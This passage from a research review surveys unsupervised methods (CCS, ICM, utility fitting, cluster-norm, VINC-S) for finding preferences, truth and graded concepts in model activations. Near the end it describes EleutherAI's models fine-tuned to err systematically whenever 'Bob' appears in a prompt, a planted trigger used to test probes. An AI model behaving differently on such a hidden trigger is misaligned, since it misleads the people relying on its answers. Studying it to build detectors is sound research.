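| Model | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order independence | Negation | Transitivity after written reasoning |
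|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 88.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 72.7 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 79.4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 11.7 | 50 | 50 | 11.7 |

The models' choices are highly transitive but follow the two simpler rules much less well. Mistral-7B has the highest transitivity in the table, but reversing the order of the summaries changes its choice in 40% of pairs, and its answers to opposite questions are consistent barely more often than chance. One possible reason is position bias. A judge that always picks the first summary is perfectly transitive if every pair follows the order of the same list, but it fails the order test every time.

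Asking the models to reason in writing before answering lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that models apply slightly different standards to different pairs when they reason this way. They also found that order independence correlates with agreement with people across prompt wordings, while transitivity correlates with how often a model repeats its own answer, so transitivity indicates a model's stability as a judge more than its accuracy.

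Stronger models violate transitivity less often. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, averaging over both orders of each pair. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 21% to 23% of the instructions, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. GPT-4-Turbo's were non-transitive for 4% when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar.

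A judge's preferences can contain few cycles on average but many on particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples for four judges, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Mistral Small's preferences formed cycles in 30% of triples on its worst document.

Position bias causes some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even where order made no difference. A judge that weighs several criteria, such as accuracy and creativity, can have circular preferences without making mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as random errors and filters them out when preparing training data, but acknowledges that some reflect genuine preferences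 of this kind.

When a model's comparisons are inconsistent, the cause affects whether a probe can find a preference scale in the activations. If the model has a consistent scale but position bias distorts its answers, a penalty for violating antisymmetry should help the probe find the scale. If the model weighs different qualities in different pairs, there is no single scale to find, and the penalty would push the probe towards another consistent quantity, such as text length.

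### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Judging texts is a task that a user sets. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models what they themselves would prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, usually ten times per prompt and in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

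P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The outcome with the higher average utility is preferred more than half the time, and higher variances bring the probability closer to one half.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their choices. Larger models also came closer to the structure that Hänni wanted to use. When Mazeika and colleagues offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes was smaller for larger models.

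They also found the utilities in the activations, using a linear probe that predicted the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as freely fitted utilities did. This is supervised probing, because the probe was trained on the model's own choices. Its rankings would also be transitive whatever it found, because it scores outcomes one at a time. Still, the result indicates that the information behind a choice is present before the model compares outcomes, which a single-item search like CCR needs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a search without labels would find the same direction.

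When a model answers "A" in both orders, averaging gives each outcome a probability of one half, which the analysis treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues support this reading by showing that averaging makes the utilities better at predicting choices that weren't used for fitting. But averaging would also improve these predictions if position bias were simply a distortion, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

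Critics have questioned whether one utility per outcome is enough. Chawla and colleagues, who showed by repeating questions that random mistakes can't explain all intransitivity, explicitly criticize this use of Thurstonian models. They found significant violations of the rule they tested for every combination of model and dataset. But their test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues allow it to vary. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula then gives A an 84% chance of being preferred to B but only a 75% chance of being preferred to C. That breaks the rule even though all three utilities are on a single scale. The result therefore rules out a single scale with uniform noise, but only weakens the case for one with varying noise.

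*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked language models to judge pairs of short stories about moral violations. It tested their judgements with three statistical models of transitive choice, which differ in how they explain variation in the answers, and found that no ordinal scale could represent many of the judgements. Earlier research had found that people's moral judgements do pass tests of this kind.

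Numerical answers are a stricter test, because a utility function should also capture how much more one item is valued than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between keeping the first and exchanging it for the second plus $10. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully.

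Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition in which the winning text would bring about a particular outcome. They compared outcomes from the top third of each model's ranking with outcomes from the bottom third.

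Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The quality of the writing could change, though. When models were told how important it was to do well, judges preferred their text 76.8% of the time. When models were given an outcome that most of them would regard as harmful, judges preferred their text to text written with no outcome 40.5% of the time.

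Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. But these questions still asked for a choice between outcomes, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured effort. The two results are compatible if the fitted utilities describe how a model answers questions about value but do not influence its behavior in other tasks. A probe for these utilities would then find how the model evaluates outcomes, not necessarily a goal it pursues.

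### Labels that predict each other

The label search by Wen and colleagues, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), assigns "True" or "False" to claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It searches for the labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

A pretrained model computes the probabilities, using the other labelled claims as examples. The number α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50. For comparisons, only violations of antisymmetry count as contradictions, not violations of transitivity.

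The search begins by labeling eight claims at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and resolves any contradiction by trying the permitted combinations of labels. It keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that don't, though less often as the search goes on, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

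Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label these claims as true or false. Antisymmetry, which requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, leaves four, but it doesn't determine whether honesty or lying is more harmless. Two of the four are mixed, for example rating honesty and cheating as the more harmless options, and their labels predict each other poorly. The other two apply one standard throughout, either harmlessness or its opposite, and the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the right one.

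This also avoids most of the direction ambiguity that affects probes, because ICM's labels are words that the model already understands.

The table gives accuracy on four tasks, two of which are comparisons. The given labels are correct answers, except for chatbot replies, where each pair's label comes from one human judgement.

| Task | ICM | Training on given labels | Training on GPT-4o's labels | CCS, best layer |
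|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot reply (comparison) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two authors is male (comparison) | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not given |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Correct solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |

People asked to guess the writers' gender were right about 60% of the time, so in this case the method recovered an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with professional human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

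CCS did little better than guessing on the chatbot replies, although the probes of Maiya and colleagues did well on a similar task. The two studies used different datasets and different kinds of model. Wen and colleagues used pretrained models, while Maiya and colleagues used chat models that had already learned from human preferences. That training may make the judgement salient enough for a probe trained without labels to find, though no one appears to have compared the two kinds of model directly.

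Without the antisymmetry rule, the labels for the chatbot replies collapse, but not every task depends on its rule this much. On common misconceptions, where the rule is that two different answers can't both be true, accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, because collapse was rare. Removing a task's rule often left the best runs as good as before but made the results more variable. The rule therefore plays much the same role as the confidence term in CCS.

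*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why those predictions are so informative. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across contexts, and shows that the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description, given what the model learned in pretraining. Searching for coherent labels therefore favours simple hypotheses, meaning ones close to patterns in human text. This fits ICM's failure on the invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which is easy to state in English but far from those patterns.

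## Which concepts lack a usable structural signature?

Most everyday concepts lack a structural signature, meaning a set of rules that they obey and other concepts don't. Some, such as "is about France", obey no rules beyond those of any yes-or-no property. Similarity breaks the rules a researcher would use to find it. Size obeys strict rules but shares them with age, price and fame. A researcher can avoid these problems by putting the concept into a sentence, such as "This text is formal", and searching for whether the sentence is true. But in experiments, that search often finds a more salient concept instead of the one in the sentence.

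### Properties with no further logic

Suppose we want to sort 100 texts by whether they are about France. The only logical constraint is that each text either is about France or isn't, which leaves 2^100 ways to sort them. The answer for one text doesn't limit the answer for any other, whereas in a ranking, transitivity means that some comparisons determine others.

Negation doesn't help identify a concept like topic either. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" are both about France, and they are equally formal. A probe for truth should give the two sentences opposite values, whereas a probe for topic should give them the same value. Penalising any difference between the two values would rule out truth, but not other topics, or the text's language and style. Joining texts doesn't help much more. A joined text mentions France if at least one of its parts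 does, but the same is true of Germany and of the letter q.

Formality has a little more structure because it comes in degrees, but "more formal than" shares its rules with every other strict order.

Topics also tend to be rare, but the normalisation in CCS is designed for balanced data. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance using language models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was wrong.

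### Similarity

People don't always treat "is similar to" as a symmetric relation. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students saw the pairs in opposite orders and rated how similar the first country was to the second. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

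Tversky explains this with a formula for the similarity of a to b:

θ × f(shared features) − α × f(features of a alone) − β × f(features of b alone)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the country they are asked about, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the shared features, 2 for North Korea's own features and 8 for China's own features. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 1.6 = 2.4, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.4 = 0.6. A penalty for asymmetry would count this difference as an error.

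*Similar, and similar concepts* (1996) traces the asymmetry to grammar. According to Trueswell's later summary, the asymmetry disappears when both countries have the same role in the sentence, as in "North Korea and China are similar". Tversky's theory also predicts this, since neither country is then the focus and α equals β. But grammar can't explain every case. In another of Tversky's experiments, people saw two letters in quick succession, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and decided whether the two were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

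Language models show little of this human bias. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the country ratings with 96 combinations of eight models, three wordings and four levels of randomness in the output. It reports a human-like effect in nine combinations, where about five would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level. Three of the eight combinations it lists use the wording "how similar are", for which Tversky's theory predicts no asymmetry. Symmetry may therefore be a better rule for models' similarity judgements than for people's.

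Similarity isn't transitive either. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was politically similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) cite earlier work which found that the weight of each feature depends on the context and the task, so two things have no single degree of similarity. There may therefore be no single, general similarity relation to search for.

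The rules for distances wouldn't be enough to identify dissimilarity, even where dissimilarity follows them. Tversky points out that these rules are very weak. Setting the distance to 0 for identical items and 1 for any two different items satisfies all of them.

"Looks the same as" isn't transitive even when only one feature matters. If 100 colour patches run from red to orange in steps too small to see, each patch looks the same as the next, but the first looks different from the last. A transitive probe must therefore either match red with orange or separate two neighbouring patches that nobody can tell apart.

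A more accurate rule would give each patch a score and count two patches as looking the same if their scores differ by less than a threshold. But this rule also describes "weighs about the same as" and "costs about the same as".

### Attributes with several dimensions

Some comparisons have no answer because they combine several qualities. If one city is cheaper and another is safer, someone may reasonably decline to say which is the better place to live. A correct probe would then give a low probability to both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". A strict order requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, so the penalty for breaking that rule is highest when the probe correctly gives both zero.

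Pairs in which neither city is better quickly become the norm as the number of qualities grows. Suppose one city counts as better only if it does better on every quality, and the qualities are independent. With d qualities, the chance that one of two random cities beats the other is 2^(1 − d), which is one half for two qualities and one sixteenth for five. With five qualities, a strict order would therefore be wrong for 15 pairs out of 16.

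A probe can avoid the penalty by weighting the qualities and adding them up. But every set of weights gives a ranking that satisfies the rules, so the rules don't determine how much weight to give safety relative to low prices. A partial order allows pairs in which neither item ranks above the other, but it excludes even fewer probes.

### Strict rules with many rivals

Size has no exceptions of this kind if it means a single quantity, such as volume. But a strict ordering doesn't distinguish size from age, price or fame, which also order things strictly. Adding rules helps only if those other concepts violate them.

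A rule that seems specific to one concept may still fit many others. Age is unusual in that everything gets older at the same rate, so a probe for age should give every item a score that rises by exactly 1 each year. This rule excludes price, fame and size, but it permits any score equal to the current year plus or minus a fixed number for each item. Subtracting the item's year of origin gives its age, but adding the number of letters in its name satisfies the rule equally well.

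### Turning a concept into a statement

A researcher can make any of these concepts fit the logic of negation by putting it as a statement to be answered yes or no. "This text is formal. Yes" and "This text is formal. No" form a contrast pair, so the CCS loss applies. The same works for "These two colours look the same". The pairwise version of CCR already does this for comparisons.

But the loss is now the same for formality, toxicity and size, so it can't distinguish between them. The search is for truth, and only the wording of the prompt specifies the concept. This fits the evidence that a single direction can be used to judge many different qualities.

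The prompt also has to describe the concept the researcher wants. When Wen and colleagues failed to recover the preference for poems that mention the sun, they had asked the model only which poem was better. The same model could probably have easily judged whether "This poem mentions the sun" was true. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their work, that the method still needs human input such as a description of the task.

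### When the prompt asks for one concept and the search finds another

If the prompt determines which concept a search finds, changing the prompt should change the result. Canavan and colleagues tested this on texts that each have two labels. They used a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared several methods:

- CCS
- the first principal component of the differences within contrast pairs
- asking the model directly
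- bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt and labels again
- an easy-to-hard probe, trained with labels on an easy task, comparing two numbers, and then applied to the harder one

Canavan and colleagues gave the unlabelled probes an advantage in the tests by using correct answers to choose the layer and to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

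The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance. For the Civil Comments dataset, which contains comments from a news site, one prompt was about toxicity and another about sexual explicitness.

| Dataset | Concept in the prompt | Which labels the answers matched |
|---|---|---|
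| LIAR | Political stance | Political stance |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political stance, except for one type of ensemble |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity at least as well as explicitness, except for bootstrapped prompting |

The prompt alone usually didn't make the search find the less salient concept. It isn't obvious how these probes could find political stance at all. They score each text by the difference between its "True" and "False" prompts, so anything that affects both prompts equally cancels out. Stance can affect the score only if it interacts with the answer, for instance if the model is more likely to accept "True" after a left-wing statement.

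### Maths problems with a distracting feature

Canavan and colleagues also added features to the maths problems to see how much each would mislead the search. Each prompt contained a question, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. They added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Feature | Change | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
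|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt mentions a professor who gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Changed by less than 2 points |

All three features have the same logical structure, because each singles out one of the two solutions, so the differences in accuracy must have another cause. Canavan and colleagues suggest salience, but they infer each feature's salience from the accuracy instead of measuring it separately.

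The professor's opinion may also shift the model's own judgement towards a wrong answer. Professors are usually right about school maths, so their opinion is good evidence when the model is uncertain. A probe that tracks the model's judgement faithfully could then become less accurate.

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster-norm to remove distracting features. It sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises the activations separately within each cluster, but it didn't help noticeably here.

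### Questions without a right answer

Putting a concept into a statement doesn't guarantee that the statement is true or false. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should score correct solutions near 1, wrong ones near 0 and value judgements in between. To test this, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

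relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores

Both kinds of claim have equal weight in the total. If half of the maths solutions score 1, the other half score 0 and every value judgement scores 0.5, relative confidence is 100%. If the value judgements are also split evenly between 0 and 1, relative confidence is 50%.

On Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%. Some still judged the maths well, with more than an 80% chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random wrong one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the low confidence figures. Some unsupervised methods learned to distinguish maths from politics instead of correct from incorrect, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every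 politically liberal answer as correct.

The confidence term makes CCS especially unsuited to such claims, since the loss has no way to register that neither answer is simply correct.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the search more reliable. One was an ensemble, which combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them tracked the right concept. The probes were either random directions or the leading principal components. In one version, each new probe was added with a positive sign if it agreed with the existing combination on more than half of the examples, and with a negative sign otherwise.

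The other approach used labels from the easy task of comparing numbers. In one version, each probe's weight in the ensemble depended on how well it did on that task. A probe that scored true comparisons above false ones 90% of the time got about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. Another version trained a single probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the main task and a supervised loss on the number comparisons.

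On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness when the prompt asked for it. On Civil Comments, they still followed toxicity when the prompt asked about explicitness. On the mixture of maths and politics, the version weighted by easy labels was less accurate on the maths than some other methods. No method did well on all the tests.

Logical rules can help a great deal when there is no such rival. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) identified bootstrapping and enforcing logical consistency as the parts of internal coherence maximisation that mattered most. A simple method that combined the two closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Shrivastava and colleagues caution that the conditions were idealised, including roughly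 balanced training sets.

### Harmful and safe statements

Harmfulness also has no logical structure of its own. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS could separate harmful statements from safe ones. They paired statements such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", then added "Yes" and "No" to each, making four prompts per pair. They trained probes with the ordinary CCS loss at every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

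They then checked whether the probes gave opposite verdicts on the two statements. This reversal, which they call polarity, wasn't part of the training loss. They used two measures besides accuracy:

- contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)
- polar consistency = ½ × [(p(safe, Yes) − p(harmful, No))² + (p(safe, No) − p(harmful, Yes))²], with a minus sign if the probe favours one statement when the prompts end in "Yes" and the other when they end in "No"

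The contradiction index is low when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. Polar consistency should be close to zero. The first two rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the third follows from the formulas.

| Probe | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
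| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

One dataset contained 622 pairs that differed by rewording or negation, and another contained 625 pairs that differed only by negation. In the second, "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so detecting the word wouldn't separate them. Across the two datasets, larger models did much better:

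| Model size | Layers with at least 62.5% accuracy | Layers with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322, while the two real datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. The probes in these models therefore responded to the meaning of "not". They describe an exception in a longer version of the paper, a DeBERTa model trained to detect hate speech. Its activations showed nearly the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not", so it probably relied on other words.

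The evidence for consistent verdicts is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. In the larger models, layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.410 and a median polar consistency of 0.055, not very different from the 0.5 and 0 that an undecided probe would get. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on any one of the three measures.

The results also don't show that the probes found harmfulness. Most of the harmful statements are false or unkind generalisations, so a probe for truth or sentiment could separate many of the pairs. Negating a statement doesn't always change whether it is harmful. "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" are both harmless, although one is false. The datasets contain no such pairs, because Sadiekh and colleagues chose one harmful and one safe statement for each pair. Adding pairs in which both statements are harmless would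 help show whether the probes track harm or truth.

### Missing structure or a more salient rival?

Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, so which feature a search finds must depend on something else. In the maths problems, it seems to have depended on salience.

A stricter rule might still have excluded some of the rivals. Joining a true left-wing statement and a false left-wing statement with "and" produces a statement that is false but still left-wing, so a search that also enforced the logic of "and" would penalise a probe that tracks political stance. Canavan and colleagues note that they didn't study consistency rules more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping. The search that failed on LIAR therefore didn't use all the structure that truth has.

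Toxicity and sexual explicitness seem to have no logical rule that distinguishes them. Two comments joined together are toxic if either one is, and the same holds for sexual explicitness. Negation also works the same way for "This comment is toxic" and "This comment is sexually explicit". A rule about how the statements combine would favour a probe that judged each statement correctly, but it couldn't identify which property the word "explicit" refers to, which the model has to know and apply.

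The results on LIAR may also come from the language model itself rather than from the search. The easy-to-hard probe learned truth from correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, which have no political content. Yet its predictions also followed political stance when the prompt was about whether political statements were correct. Llama 3.1 8B may lack the facts behind many PolitiFact statements and may estimate their truth partly from their politics. If so, the probe could have found the model's own estimate of what is true, and a stricter rule wouldn't make that estimate less political.

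## What must be added to single out the intended concept?

Every order of the items satisfies the ranking rules, so a researcher who wants to find size rather than fame has to add something that distinguishes them. The options are labelled items, labelled comparisons, agreement between prompts, and assumptions about how concepts vary from one text to another. Using a small number of labels has worked best so far. In image models, two examples from opposite ends of a scale can be enough to recover much of the order. Extra consistency rules have helped little, and the theorems that guarantee recovery without labels depend on conditions that lists of real things rarely meet.

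### One known pair, or two known extremes

A single labelled pair, such as Russia above Malta, is enough to establish which end of the probe's scale means "larger". If the probe puts Malta higher, the researcher reverses the scale. The pair doesn't rule out that the probe ranks countries by fame, because Russia is also more famous than Malta. A second pair can rule this out if its order by size differs from its order by fame. For example, Kazakhstan is larger than Switzerland but less famous.

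Which pairs the researcher labels matters more than how many. Suppose the more famous country is also the larger one in three quarters of all pairs. A probe for fame would then pass five random checks about 24% of the time, but it would fail a single check on Kazakhstan and Switzerland, where the smaller country is more famous. But to choose such a pair deliberately, the researcher has to think of fame beforehand.

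Labelling one example at each end of a scale can replace the search. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, studied embeddings, the vectors that an image model computes for photos. They subtracted the embedding of a photo at the low end of a scale from that of a photo at the high end, and ranked other photos along the resulting direction. On Adience, a set of face photos in eight age groups, rankings made from two photos had an average rank correlation with age of about 0.75. A linear probe fitted to the same number of age-labelled photos had a correlation near 0.

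Probes improve as they are trained on more labels. About 1,000 labelled faces were enough to close 95% of the gap between an untrained network and a probe trained on more than 11,000. For ratings of how attractive a photo is, the probe needed 8,000 to 16,000 of the 230,000 labels.

The study covered seven image models, nine datasets and seven attributes. Three of the models are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For these models, a researcher can also define a direction with two opposite text prompts. The table gives average rank correlations for some of the attributes.

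| Attribute | Untrained network | Labelled probe | Labelled probe, CLIP only | Two text prompts, CLIP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Number of people in a crowd | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Decade of the photo | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Head turned up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
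| Head tilted sideways | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The text prompts did worse than labels on every attribute, even though Sonthalia and colleagues searched 100 pairs of prompts for each. For the last two attributes, no choice of extremes is likely to help much, because even a probe trained on all the labels orders the photos poorly.

A direction defined by two photos captures every difference between them. Photos of a child and an elderly person may differ in lighting or background as well as age. Averaging several photos at each end reduces these accidental differences, but it doesn't remove attributes that regularly occur together. A direction trained on one set of attractiveness ratings correlated at 0.45 with the ratings in another set, but at 0.49 with the number of people in photos of Shanghai. The same problem arises in a language model when Russia and Malta define a direction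 for size, because they also differ in fame and population.

### Known comparisons without scores

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score them. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses rank pairing, a method that uses only comparisons. The data are random pairs of images, each pair labelled with which image shows the larger object. A generative model learns to produce such images from a list of hidden numbers, and training also requires the first hidden number to be higher for the image with the larger object.

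They proved that if the model reproduces the pairs and their labels perfectly, objects of equal size have the same first number, whatever their shape or colour. They call this property consistency. Suppose a red cube and a blue cube have the same size but the red one has a higher number. A very slightly larger blue cube would still have a lower number than the red one, and the model would get that comparison wrong. Correct answers for all pairs therefore rule out colour, fame and every other rival concept, although they don't determine the spacing of the scale.

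Rank pairing doesn't guarantee that changing the first number changes only the object's size. The object might also become redder. To rule this out, Shu and colleagues need comparisons for every attribute, or further data about the other attributes. Heinzerling and Inui saw a similar side effect in language models. When they pushed activations along a direction for birth year, the models' answers about death year also changed.

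The proof assumes that an image determines every attribute exactly, that the attributes vary without certain kinds of gap, and that the trained model matches the distribution of the data perfectly. Experiments on five sets of images mostly agreed with the theory. In 864 models trained on one of these sets, the two properties also tended to occur together, which the theory doesn't require. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the networks rather than the labels, so some of the success in practice is not guaranteed by the proof.

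A language model's activations for "Kenya" are unlikely to determine Kenya's exact area, and a list of countries provides a limited number of comparisons. A linear probe with 768 weights can generally fit 768 comparisons even when the labels are wrong. The comparisons must therefore far outnumber the weights, or the search must run in a space with far fewer dimensions. CCR's margin loss uses no labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

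### Agreement between prompts

A true statement remains true when someone rewords it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, added this rule to the search for truth in a method called VINC-S. The method scores each statement along a direction and looks for the direction that best combines four properties:

- variance: different statements get very different scores
- invariance: paraphrases of a statement get similar scores
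- negative covariance: when a statement scores high, its negation scores low
- supervision: any statements with known labels have averages that lie far apart

Each property is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard matrix calculation finds the best direction without training. The direction's sign remains arbitrary, and EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose it.

The analysis behind VINC-S also changes how to read the comparison between CCS and the first principal component. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the two prompts in a contrast pair. Then

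Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first principal component of the differences maximises the left side. It therefore favours directions with high variance and directions along which the two prompts have opposite scores, as the rule for negation roughly requires. Because this simple method already contains some of the logic, its good results don't show that the logic is useless. Single-item prompts have no contrast pair, so their first principal component measures only variation.

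EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions with truthful answers, then tested them on harder questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored a true statement above a false one 64.8% of the time, compared with 63% for a purely supervised direction and 61.1% for a mixture of variance and negation. Variance helped, paraphrases helped slightly if at all, and the negation term made the results worse. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

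Paraphrases would probably also do little to single out the intended ranking. They exclude probes that respond to wording, but not a probe that tracks how famous a country is, since fame doesn't change with the wording. Converses exclude more, because they rule out a probe for fame that ignores the adjective. Requiring one direction to work for several tasks, such as size, age and price, could even be harmful. It would favour whatever the tasks share, such as a general scale from low to high, over the concept the researcher wants.

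Another approach is to remove rival concepts before the search starts. Laurito and colleagues do this in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by normalising activations within groups of similar contrast pairs. They group the pairs by the average of the two prompts' activations. That average should contain little information about which answer is true, so the normalisation shouldn't remove the distinction between true and false answers. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on film reviews with a planted distraction.

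| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation within groups | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Stated opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This is a large improvement when the distraction sorts the prompts into distinct groups, but fame is graded, so it may not form groups. The method would also be risky with CCR's single-item prompts, which have no second prompt to average with. If the groups were large and small countries, normalising within them would remove most of the information about size.

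### Assumptions about how concepts vary

Identification theorems give conditions under which the data determine the concepts without labels. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that many of these theorems have the same form. Each one assumes restrictions on how the concepts vary and on how they combine to produce activations. The data then determine the concepts up to the changes that both restrictions allow.

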